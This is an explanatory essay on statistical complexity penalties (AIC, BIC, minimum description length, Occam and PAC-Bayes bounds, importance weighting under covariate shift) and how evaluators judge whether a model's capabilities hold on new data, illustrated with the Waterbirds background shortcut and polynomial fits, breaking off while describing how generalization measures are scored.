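# Complexity penalties and whether a learned model's capabilities hold on new data

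## What an evaluator has to decide

A complexity penalty is an amount added to a hypothesis's error score for being complicated, so that when two hypotheses fit the data about equally well, the simpler one scores better. Statisticians use such penalties to choose between curves. People who evaluate AI models also use them, sometimes as a formula and sometimes as an informal preference for simpler hypotheses, to judge whether a model that did well on some data will do well on other data.

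In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset for models that sort photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. They cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training pictures, they put 95% of the water birds on water and 95% of the land birds on land. That leaves 56 water birds on land in a training set of 4,795 pictures. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, still uses the dataset as a controlled test of how much a model relies on the background.

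Suppose a network trained on these pictures classifies about 95% of them correctly. It could be identifying birds by their bills, feet and plumage, with occasional mistakes on hard photographs. Or it could be ignoring the bird and answering "water bird" whenever the picture contains water, which is right 95% of the time because the background matches the bird that often. An evaluator cannot tell from the total score which rule the network follows. A list of the individual errors would help, because the background rule fails on exactly the mismatched pictures. But the training set has only about 240 of those, and a large enough network could follow the background and memorize the exceptions, leaving no training errors to examine.

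### The terms, applied to the birds

A *capability* is what a model can do across a stated range of tasks, as distinct from its score on one test. For example, "It can tell water birds from land birds in photographs taken anywhere" is a claim about capability, whereas "It gets 95% on these pictures" is a score. The capability claim is risky mainly because it covers photographs taken anywhere. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term similarly but also includes how competently the system performs and under what conditions.

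*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) says that people test a system to predict how it will behave outside the test. A score alone predicts this badly, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard items as well as on the model. Easier photographs raise the score without changing what the model can do. Testing everything is impossible, since five features of a bird photograph (say species, background, light, distance and angle) with ten settings each already give 100,000 combinations. The evaluator therefore has to infer the capability from a limited set of scores, and the inference can go wrong in either direction. A network can succeed without the capability by using the background rule, or fail despite having it, for instance if someone feeds it pictures at a size it cannot handle. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having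 the capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully.

A *distribution* is the source from which inputs come, together with the frequency of each kind of input. Waterbirds, for example, has four kinds of picture (each type of bird on each type of background), and two of them make up most of its training distribution. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model or hypothesis was fitted on and the one it is used on. Data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same distribution as the fitting data and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday examples of shift, such as a recommender system trained on users in the United States and deployed in other countries, or an image classifier trained on photographs and shown paintings.

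A shift can occur without any new kind of input. If half the water birds in the next batch of pictures are on land, every kind of picture in it also occurred in training, and only the frequencies have changed. That change is enough to make the background rule fail. Some definitions are narrower. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links out-of-distribution failure to inputs, environments or tasks that were absent from training, and on a strict reading, a batch with familiar kinds of picture in new proportions would not count.

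*Training loss* is the average error on the data used for fitting, and *test loss* is the average error on fresh data. The *generalization gap* is test loss minus training loss. The background rule errs on 5% of the training pictures and about 5% of fresh pictures made the same way, so its gap is about zero. On a batch where backgrounds match birds only half the time, it errs on half the pictures, and the gap is 45 percentage points. The rule is the same in both cases, so a generalization gap means little unless the evaluator knows where the fresh data came from.

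Developers usually train several networks with different settings and keep one. Choosing among them by a stated criterion is called *model selection*, and the data held back from training for that choice are called *validation data*. These are usually a random part of the available data. With the birds, a random part would have the same 95% skew as the rest, so a network that follows the background would look about as good as one that follows the bird and gets 5% of the photographs wrong. Sagawa and colleagues instead gave their validation set equal numbers of land birds on land and on water, and did the same for water birds, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare combinations. They warn that this is not typical, and that they would expect tuning for the rare combinations to be harder and noisier with skewed validation data. This matters when interpreting results on Waterbirds, because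 the model was chosen using data with a different distribution from the training data.

The *intended rule* is the one the evaluator hopes the model has learned, and it is also correct on the new data. A *shortcut* is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all or nearly all of the training data but fails when the data change. The background rule, which agrees on 95% of the training pictures, counts as a shortcut. "Intended" refers to what people want from the model, so for someone who wanted to sort photographs by habitat, the background rule would be the intended one.

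*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies rules by how many tests they pass. Only some possible rules fit the training data, only some of those also work on new data from the same distribution, and only some of those still work when the distribution changes. Shortcuts are the rules that fail at this last step. In the paper's toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position in the frame if stars and moons always sit in different corners. All of these rules pass any test made of more pictures from the same source. Only a test that breaks the pattern, for example by varying the sizes at random, can distinguish them.

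### Overfitting, and why simplicity looks like the remedy

A rule can also fail at an earlier step, by fitting the training data but not new data of the same kind. This is called *overfitting*, and curve fitting shows it best. The introductory essay *Complexity Penalties in Statistical Learning* uses the example of pairs of numbers, such as a day's temperature and the number of ice creams sold that day. Some true relationship links the two, and each day's sales fluctuate around it by chance. The essay fits polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 15 to the points, each time choosing the curve with the smallest average squared distance from them. Degree 1 gives a straight line, degree 2 allows one bend, and degree 15 allows up to fourteen.

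The degree-15 curve looks best on the original points because it has enough freedom to bend towards each of them. But part of each point's position is noise, and the curve has followed that too. It does badly on a second set of points from the same source, where the noise is different. The line is too stiff to follow the relationship, and the degree-2 curve predicts the new points best. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points can pass through all of them, so its training loss would be zero even if the sales figures were pure noise. A bird classifier that recognised each training photograph by a particular twig or smudge would be doing the same thing.

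A preference for simple hypotheses looks like the natural remedy for overfitting, mostly because there are few simple hypotheses and many complicated ones. If a simple hypothesis fits a lot of data, luck is a poor explanation, because there were few candidates and each wrong one had many chances to fail. There are so many complicated hypotheses that some will fit any data, so a good fit by one of them is weak evidence. A complexity penalty corrects for this. The degree-15 curve has to fit better than the degree-2 curve by enough to outweigh the penalty for its thirteen extra coefficients, and fitting noise will not usually improve the fit that much. The penalty can also shrink as data accumulate, since noise is harder to fit across thousands of points than across twenty.

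### Three things that can be simple

With a polynomial, it is clear what the complexity penalty applies to, because the curve is the thing fitted, the claim about the world and the full account of how the model makes predictions. With a neural network, these are three separate objects, and they are easy to confuse.

The trained network is a large collection of numbers called parameters. It might count as simple because it has few parameters, because their values are small, or because a short program could reproduce its behaviour. The evaluator's hypothesis is a claim about what the network can do, such as "it can tell water birds from land birds on any background". An explanation of the network is a claim about its inner workings, such as that certain parts respond to webbed feet and that the final answer depends mainly on those parts.

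Penalising a network's complexity does not simplify the claim an evaluator makes about it. Suppose a developer applies such a penalty during training and ends up with a smaller network. The evaluator's claim that the network recognises birds on any background is as long as before, and the smaller size alone does not make it more likely to be true. If water is easier to detect than a bill, the smaller network may even rely on water where a larger one would not.

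Penalising complex hypotheses about a model can also lead an evaluator to reject the correct one. A network might classify images by the bird when the bird fills the frame, and otherwise by the background, except for gulls. An evaluator who strongly prefers simple hypotheses will choose "it recognises water birds" instead, which fits nearly all the same results. Evaluators of language models face the same choice on a larger scale. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis of a general capability, but also fits a collection of narrower hypotheses, on which success depends on things like familiar interfaces, short tasks or overlap with the training data. Testing another subject does not by itself show which explanation is right. The general hypothesis is simpler, but it also claims far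 more about untested tasks.

A five-component diagram of a network is easy to read, but the network may have billions of parameters and do much that the diagram leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current techniques for explaining models' inner workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Cutting the diagram from five components to three simplifies the explanation but doesn't change what the network does.

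### Two questions about new data

Someone who asks whether a model's performance will hold may mean on more data of the same kind or on data of another kind. In the bird example, data of the same kind would be new pictures in which the bird still matches the background 95% of the time. Data of another kind might be photographs from a city park, where ducks walk on the grass.

The counting argument for simplicity helps answer the same-kind question. A simple rule with a good record probably did not get that record by luck, so it should keep performing well while the source stays the same. The background rule is simple, fits the data, and will stay right about 95% of the time on pictures from the same source. But the argument does not cover ducks on grass. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*: two rules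 can both fit the training data and have comparable guarantees for data of the same kind, yet disagree on other data, and the guarantees do not reflect that disagreement. The simplest rule that fits can even be the shortcut itself.

The evaluator also has to define "another kind" before anyone can answer the question. Yu and colleagues note that no model can cope when the new data bear no resemblance to the old, and that one model can hardly handle even all reasonable shifts. The evaluator should therefore specify the change, such as the same birds on different backgrounds or different species on the same backgrounds, because a network may well handle one of these and fail on the other.

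The evaluator's options depend on how much of the new data they have, and Yu and colleagues sort the available methods on that basis. If the evaluator has new photographs that an ornithologist has labelled, they can test the network directly, though building a fair test takes some care. If the new photographs are unlabelled, they can try to predict the network's accuracy from its confidence, or from how much several networks agree. If they have no new photographs, they can use only the properties of the network and its training data. Complexity penalties are most tempting in this last case because the evaluator can compute them immediately.

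The difference between the two questions matters in practice for AI models in general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that a benchmark score may overstate or understate what a system can do once deployed, depending on how the test environment differs from the real one.

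Before any new data exist, an evaluator can compute a complexity penalty for a given hypothesis, then rank several trained networks in the hope that the order will hold on new data. The simplest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut, so the evaluator next has to work out which rule a network is likely to have learned and test the network on data chosen so that the candidate rules give different answers. If a model faces hundreds of different tests, the evaluator also has to infer a few capabilities from the many scores. Finally, the evaluator has to decide how complex an explanation of the network's workings can be, and check whether the explanation still matches the network on inputs not used to build it.

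## Computing a complexity penalty

Statisticians have derived how large a complexity penalty should be for some kinds of model, so an evaluator doesn't always have to set it by feel. The polynomial curves from the previous section are the easiest case. For these, the penalty estimates how far the training loss understates the loss on new data, so adding it to the training loss gives an estimate of test loss.

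### Why the training loss is too low

We have n data points, where each output y equals a true value f(x) plus random noise. The noise has mean zero and variance s², and is independent across points. Least squares chooses the polynomial of degree p, which has p+1 coefficients, with the smallest average squared distance from the outputs. The height of the fitted curve at a given x is ŷ. To measure how well the curve predicts, we compare it with a hypothetical new output y* at each original input, which has the same true value but new noise.

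The curve misses the new output y* because it differs from the truth f and because y* has noise of its own. The new noise is independent of the curve, so the expected squared error is the sum E(f − ŷ)² + s². For the old output y, the noise and the curve are related, because the fit pulled the curve towards y, noise included. Multiplying out the square gives the same sum minus 2Cov(y, ŷ), where the covariance measures how strongly an output affects its own fitted value. Averaged over the points, the loss on new outputs therefore exceeds the training loss by (2/n) × ΣCov(y, ŷ). In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) call this difference the optimism of the fit. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) note in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that it takes this form for any fitting method.

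A polynomial of degree 0 fitted by least squares is a flat line at the average of the outputs. Each output has weight 1/n in that average, so its covariance with its own fitted value is s²/n, and the n covariances sum to s². Each additional coefficient adds another s² to the sum. (In matrix terms, the fitted values are a projection of the outputs onto a space with p+1 dimensions, and the trace of a projection is its dimension.) A polynomial of degree p has p+1 coefficients, so the sum is s²(p+1) and the optimism is 2s²(p+1)/n.

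The penalty has a factor of 2 because it must account for two effects of a useless coefficient. The coefficient fits some noise, which lowers the training loss by s²/n on average. That noise will not recur, so the coefficient also raises the loss on new outputs by s²/n.

Suppose n = 100, s² = 1, and the best curves of degree 1, 2 and 15 have training losses of 1.40, 1.02 and 0.90. They have 2, 3 and 16 coefficients, so the penalties are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.32, and the estimated test losses are 1.44, 1.08 and 1.22. Degree 2 has the lowest estimated test loss. Going from degree 1 to degree 2 cut the training loss by 0.38, while a useless coefficient would have cut it by about 0.01. The next thirteen coefficients cut it by a total of 0.12, which is close to the 0.13 expected from thirteen useless ones.

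In practice the evaluator doesn't know s² and has to estimate it. A common estimate is the residual error of the largest model, corrected for its number of coefficients. Here that is 0.90 × 100/84, or about 1.07, which doesn't change the ranking. The formula also needs at least as many points as coefficients. A reader of *Complexity Penalties in Statistical Learning* objected that the penalty seems very low when there are equally many of each and the curve passes through every point. The training loss is then zero and the penalty is 2s². That is exactly right for new outputs at the old inputs, where the error is the new noise plus the old noise that the curve has memorized. But the curve may swing wildly between the points, and the formula doesn't measure that. Patil and colleagues point out that very large models that reproduce their training outputs exactly therefore all get the same classical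 penalty, whether they are smooth or wild between the points. This is one reason researchers have built other measures for neural networks.

The penalty also assumes that the evaluator chose the variables before looking at the data. Tibshirani's *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares best-subset selection, which tries every combination of variables and keeps the one that fits best, with the lasso, which shrinks coefficients and drops some along the way. When the two end up with the same number of variables, the training loss from best-subset selection generally understates the loss on new data by much more. For example, if someone tries 100 useless variables that are unrelated to each other and keeps the best, that variable lowers the training loss by between seven and eight times s²/n, but the formula accounts for a reduction of only s²/n. The same problem arises when someone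 tries many hypotheses about a network and reports the neatest.

### AIC, BIC and the Bayes factor

Squared error suits curves, but many models give probabilities. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the early 1970s, extends the same correction to them:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

Here L is the likelihood, the probability the fitted model assigns to the observed data, and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower AIC is better. If the noise is normally distributed with known variance s², −2 ln L equals n/s² times the training loss plus a constant, so AIC ranks the three polynomials in the same order as before.

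Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), from 1978, looks almost the same but has a different origin:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

It approximates a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If a hypothesis has a free parameter, the probability of the data under that hypothesis is an average over the parameter's possible values, weighted by how plausible each value was before the data were seen.

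Suppose a coin lands heads 16 times in 20 flips. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which has no free parameters. The other is that it has some unknown chance of heads, which is one free parameter. The best-fitting chance is 0.8, which makes the observed flips 47 times as probable as a fair coin does. The value of −2 ln L, where lower is better, is 27.7 for the fair coin and 20.0 for the biased coin. AIC adds 2 to the biased coin's score, which leaves it 5.7 lower than the fair coin's. BIC adds ln 20, about 3.0, which leaves it 4.7 lower.

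The exact Bayes factor can also be computed for the coin. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the average probability of the flips under the bias hypothesis is 10.3 times their probability under the fair one. This is lower than the factor of 47 because the bias hypothesis also allows chances like 0.2, which fit the flips poorly and lower the average. Averaging therefore penalizes the free parameter without an explicit penalty term. BIC approximates this effect. With n data points, the data typically narrow each parameter to a range whose width is proportional to 1/√n, so averaging reduces the best-fit probability by a factor of about √n per parameter. For the coin, this gives odds of 47/√20, or about 10.6, close to the exact 10.3.

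These odds reflect only the evidence from the flips, so they still have to be multiplied by the prior odds. If fair coins are ten times as common as biased ones, a coin that lands heads 16 times is about equally likely to be fair or biased. BIC also ignores how plausible each parameter value was before the flips. If we were sure that any bias favoured heads, and spread the prior evenly over probabilities of heads from 0.5 to 1, the exact Bayes factor would be 20.5, but BIC would still give 10.6. The part BIC leaves out matters less as data accumulate, but with few data points and many parameters it can be as large as the penalty itself.

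BIC's penalty exceeds AIC's from eight data points upwards, and the difference keeps growing. Here are the polynomials again, with both penalties in units of training loss:

| Degree | Coefficients | Training loss | With AIC's penalty | With BIC's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 |

Degree 2 wins both ways, but BIC moves the degree-15 curve from second place to last.

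The penalties differ because the criteria have different aims. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict more data of the same kind. BIC approximates how probable it is that a hypothesis produced the data. Suppose the candidates include the true hypothesis and a rival with one useless extra parameter. With a large sample, AIC picks the rival about 16% of the time, and more data do not reduce this. BIC picks it about 3% of the time with 100 points and 0.2% with 10,000, which is an advantage if the aim is to find the true hypothesis. But often no candidate is true, and some are just more accurate than others. In regression, AIC then comes as close as possible to the lowest prediction error in the long run, while BIC may not. When data are scarce, BIC can also drop a parameter that matters.

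An evaluator therefore has reason to use AIC to estimate how a fitted model will do on more of the same data, and BIC to identify which of a few precise hypotheses is correct. Neither criterion shows whether all the candidates are bad.

### Counting bits

Minimum description length (MDL) derives a similar penalty from data compression, where the goal is to send the data in as few bits as possible. In the two-part version, the sender first describes a hypothesis and then uses it to describe the data. An outcome with probability P under the hypothesis takes about log₂(1/P) bits to describe, so a hypothesis that predicts well makes the second part short. The best hypothesis minimizes the total length of the two parts.

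Encoding the 20 flips takes 20 bits if the code assumes a fair coin. If it assumes a 0.8 chance of heads, the flips take 14.4 bits, but the sender must first state the 0.8. Choosing it from the 21 values 0/20, 1/20, ..., 20/20 takes 4.4 bits, for a total of 18.8. Choosing from a coarser list (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) takes only 2.3 bits. The best value on that list is 0.7, which encodes the flips in 15.2 bits, so the total falls to 17.5. The finer list's extra precision takes more bits to state than it saves. In general, the useful precision with n observations is about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits per parameter to state. This is BIC's penalty in different units.

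The same accounting works for Waterbirds. Suppose the receiver already has the 4,795 training pictures and needs only the labels. Sending them one by one takes 4,795 bits. The background rule gets 95% of them right, and correcting its mistakes takes about 1,370 bits with an efficient code. A rule that recognizes every bird needs no corrections, so MDL will choose it only if its description is less than 1,370 bits longer than that of the background rule. That is around 170 bytes, which is very little space to describe bills, feet and plumage. The exact lengths depend on the language the sender uses to write the rules.

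Description length also leads to a guarantee, often called the Occam bound. It concerns rules that make no training errors, and Yang and colleagues give a short proof. Fix a language for describing rules before seeing the data, then draw n examples independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

error ≤ (description length × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

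where the error is the rule's chance of being wrong on a fresh example from that distribution.

A rule that is wrong with probability p gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). Any single bad rule is therefore very unlikely to get them all right when n is large, but there are many bad rules, and one might do so by chance. To keep this total risk to at most δ, the proof allows each rule a share of δ × 2^(−length), where length is the length of the rule's description. If no complete description is the beginning of another, the quantities 2^(−length) sum to at most 1 over all rules, so the shares sum to at most δ. Setting e^(−np) equal to a rule's share and solving for p gives the bound on its error, which is looser for longer descriptions because their shares are smaller. The probability that any rule gets all n examples right but has an error above its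 bound is then at most δ.

A rule of 1,000 bits that fits 10,000 examples has an error of at most about 7%, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The bound holds for all the rules at once, so, unlike the polynomial penalty, it is not weakened by searching through them. Yang and colleagues observe that choosing from a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits, which here would raise the bound by 0.14 percentage points.

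The bound is much weaker for a neural network. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to write out in full. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1,100 on the error rate, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing the limit down to 10% would take about 110 million examples, unless someone finds a much shorter description of the same network. Rules that make some training errors, like the background rule, need a variant of the bound whose penalty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 examples, this variant allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 19 percentage points.

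### What happens when the inputs move

All these results are about data from the same source as the original data. The optimism calculation placed the new outputs at the old inputs, which Rosset and Tibshirani call the critical assumption to relax for realistic prediction. They prove that least squares does no better, on average, on fresh inputs from the same distribution than at the old inputs. For smooth curves with few coefficients and many points, the difference is usually small. AIC estimates the same kind of loss and has the same restriction. In the Occam proof, p is the error rate on the distribution that supplied the examples, so the conclusion limits the error only on that distribution. A Bayes factor is a little different because it is about which hypothesis produced the data, and a true hypothesis may be useful elsewhere. But the favored hypothesis helps only if it covers the new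 conditions. For example, twenty flips of a coin are evidence about flipping it, and the same coin may behave differently when spun on a table.

A straight-line fit shows how much the variance of a prediction can grow when the inputs change. If a line is fitted by least squares to 100 inputs spread evenly over −1 to 1, the general formula that Patil and colleagues use for this variance reduces to s²(1/n + x²/Σxᵢ²), with Σxᵢ² about 33.3. The first term comes from uncertainty about the line's height and the second from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the centre. The variance averages 0.02s² over the fitted points. At x = 3 it is 0.01s² + 0.27s² = 0.28s², fourteen times as much.

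If the true relationship is a straight line, the fitted line's expected squared error at x = 3 is 1.28s², only moderately above the 1.02s² expected from the penalized training loss. The gap is much larger if the true relationship is curved. Let s² = 1 and let the true relationship be x + 0.3x². Between −1 and 1 the bend is so slight that the line has an expected penalized loss of 1.028 and the degree-2 curve 1.030, which narrowly favours the line. At x = 3 the line is off by 2.6 on average, and its expected squared error is about 8.0. The degree-2 curve has the right shape, but 100 points give such an imprecise estimate of its curvature that its expected squared error at x = 3 is about 9.7. For both models, the penalized loss is a good estimate of the loss between −1 and 1 but far too low at x = 3.

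More data between −1 and 1 would help in this case because the relationship bends within that range, but it would not help if the relationship changed only outside it. For example, ice-cream sales might rise steadily with temperature and then collapse in a heatwave that keeps people indoors.

Patil and colleagues include the change of inputs in their measure of complexity. They define a model's complexity as the number of coefficients that ordinary least squares would need to show the same gap between training loss and test loss. When the test inputs come from a different distribution, they split this number into parts due to variance, bias and the shift. In a simulation with a linear truth, they compared ridge regression (least squares with shrunken coefficients), nearest neighbours, and random forests, which average many decision trees. Nearest neighbours had the smallest part due to variance,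 ridge regression the smallest due to bias, and random forests the smallest due to the shift. Which model counts as simplest therefore depends on the inputs it will be tested on. However, the method needs an estimate of the loss on the shifted data, so it is better suited to explaining a failure than to forecasting one.

### Shimodaira's criterion

An evaluator who knows how the inputs will change can correct for it. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered the case in which the inputs come from a new distribution while the relationship between input and output stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, "covariate" being their word for an input. The remedy is to give each training point the weight

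w(x) = (density of x in the new distribution) / (density of x in the old one)

so that inputs which will become more common count for more.

Suppose again that the share of Waterbirds pictures with matching backgrounds falls from 95% to half. A matched training picture gets weight 0.5/0.95, about 0.53, and a mismatched one gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. The background rule misclassifies only the mismatched pictures, which make up 5% of the training set, so its weighted loss is 0.05 × 10 = 50%, the same as its error rate on the new pictures. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, since much of the weight falls on about 240 pictures. The estimate from the 4,795 weighted pictures is about as precise as one from roughly 900 unweighted pictures.

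Weighting the training loss does not remove its optimism, so a penalty is still necessary. Shimodaira's criterion, in the form that *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) gives, is

−2 Σ w(x) ln p(y|x) + 2 tr(J H⁻¹)

The sum is the weighted log-likelihood of the fitted model, and the trace replaces AIC's parameter count. H measures how sharply the weighted fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and J measures how much the gradient of the weighted log-likelihood varies from point to point at those values. When all the weights are 1 and the model has the right form, J equals H, so the trace is the number of parameters and the criterion becomes AIC.

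Under covariate shift, correcting the penalty alone would not be enough. *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* (2015) explains that criteria like AIC usually work well, even though their derivations assume that the candidate model contains the truth, because the likelihood part is a reasonable estimate of the loss by itself. This no longer holds under covariate shift, where a criterion derived under the same assumption was badly biased for models that were too simple.

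Shimodaira also used the criterion to decide how strongly to weight the points during fitting. If the model has the wrong form, the best line for cool days is not the best line for hot ones, so full weighting is best with a large sample and partial weighting with a moderate one. If the form is right, the unweighted fit is best, because the same curve is correct everywhere and weighting only adds noise. Cao, Imori and Ing (2025), in *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria*, extend the approach to regressions with far more variables than data points, capping very large weights to keep the fit stable. They also find that an unweighted criterion can work when the full model is correct and the shift is moderate. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, offer a Bayesian counterpart.

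A related method weights held-out data instead of adding a penalty. In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) multiply each held-out error by its weight and prove that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the loss on the new inputs, for any model and any measure of loss. Held-out errors are useful when a network has memorized the exceptions to the background rule, because its training errors are zero under any weights but it will make mistakes on held-out pictures. In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, and used each kind of cross-validation to choose how strongly to apply the weights when fitting the line. The average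 test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. The best possible choices would have given 0.069.

All of this depends on knowing enough about the new distribution to compute w(x) at every training input, and on the relationship between input and output staying the same. The old data must also cover the new range, at least thinly. Cao and colleagues assume that the two distributions cover the same inputs, and Sugiyama and colleagues describe their setting as "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few training points. In the straight-line example, there are no training points around x = 3, so no finite weights could make the old points represent the new one.

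Unlabelled inputs from the new source are enough to estimate the weights. When Sugiyama and colleagues estimated them from 100 such inputs, their results got only slightly worse, but each input was a single number. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reports that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when the distributions are far apart, and that full weighting is numerically unstable with small samples. For photographs, the evaluator would have to estimate how much more common each picture will become. This is feasible when only the proportions of four known kinds of picture change, but much harder when the new photographs come from a city park. Before any photographs from the park exist, the evaluator would have to guess the weights.

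## Ranking trained networks before the new data arrive

Suppose a developer has trained 48 networks on the Waterbirds pictures, each with different settings, and wants to install one in the city park. Nobody has taken photographs there yet, so Shimodaira's weights can't be computed, and the validation pictures all come from the old source. The evaluator can still compute a number from each network and its training data, rank the networks by it, and hope that the ranking matches how well they perform in the park.

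A complexity measure needs less accuracy to rank networks than to estimate the size of a loss, as AIC must do in the previous section. A measure used only for ranking can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, provided the factor is the same for every network.

### Why counting parameters fails

Parameter count, which AIC and BIC both penalize, is a poor guide for ranking neural networks. As larger and larger models are fitted to the same data, the test loss usually falls at first, then rises as the models begin to fit noise, and peaks around the size at which a model can only just fit every training point. Beyond that size it often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*.

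When a polynomial has just enough coefficients to fit every data point, only one curve fits, however wildly it swings. With many more coefficients, many curves fit, and common fitting methods produce one with small coefficients, which tends to be smoother. Adding parameters can therefore make a model better or worse, depending on which side of the peak in error on new data it is on. Parameter count also can't rank candidates that share an architecture, because it is the same for all of them.

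### Measures computed from the trained network

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements, most of which depend on the trained weights. The simplest is a *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. One variant measures how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. Another multiplies together the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The product limits how far a small change in a picture can move the network's output.

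A *margin* is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. When the margin is large, the scores would have to change a lot before the network's answer changed. But doubling all the parameters of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answers, so researchers often divide a weight norm by the margin instead of using the margin alone.

*Sharpness* is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. One way to compute it is to move the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and record the rise. A closely related quantity is λ_max, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. At a minimum, moving the weights a small distance r in that direction raises the loss by about ½λ_max r². The argument for preferring flat minima is based on description length. If the weights can move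 a little without affecting the loss, a few digits are enough to specify each one, so the network has a shorter description than its parameter count suggests.

A known weakness of sharpness is that two networks can give identical answers to every picture and still get different scores. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it doesn't affect the network's answers, but it can change the network's sharpness.

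*PAC-Bayes* measures turn tolerance of noise into a guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The Occam bound charged for the description of a single rule. A PAC-Bayes bound is about a cloud of networks, made by adding random noise to the trained weights, and it compares this cloud with another one that the evaluator fixed before seeing the data. In the version that Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, compute, the bound is

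error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

where both errors are averages over the noisy networks, n is the number of examples, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained cloud is from the earlier one and takes the place of description length. A network that tolerates a lot of noise can have a wide cloud, which usually makes KL smaller. With 40,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 4,000 (about 5,800 bits), the true error is at most 22 percentage points above the training error. That is loose, but the Occam formula gave a meaningless answer for a network of a million parameters. Like the Occam bound, this one covers only data from the original source.

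Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure the function that a network computes rather than its weights. They blend two inputs from the data, moving gradually from one to the other, and record how the network's output changes. Then they fit a polynomial to that record, written as a weighted sum of standard curves of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, .... The polynomial's *effective degree* is Σ k|c_k|, and the network's score is the average effective degree over many pairs of inputs. If the output along one path is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the degree-1 curve, the effective degree is 0.4. Adding a ripple of 0.1 times the degree-5 curve raises it to 0.9. They weight each degree by the size of its coefficient because the ordinary degree would jump from 1 to 5 however small the ripple was.

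They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in 27 configurations, and effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than sharpness or the weight norm did. They also examined versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, that other researchers had adapted to a large image dataset. Among versions trained on blended pictures, as the gap grew, effective degree rose and sharpness fell. For each measure, though, they report whichever variant correlated best, and an evaluator who has only the networks cannot know which variant that will be. These comparisons also used the ordinary gap between training and test data from the same benchmark.

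Another candidate, the prequential code length, scores a network on each new batch of examples before the network trains on them. It is more useful for predicting which rule a network will learn than for ranking trained networks.

### How researchers score a measure

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison. They trained more than 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and on a collection of house numbers from street photographs. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained each network until its training loss reached a fixed threshold. For each network they computed 40 measures, none of which could use validation data.

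To score a measure, they checked for every pair of networks whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalization gap. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed ranking. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means the measure orders 60% of pairs correctly.

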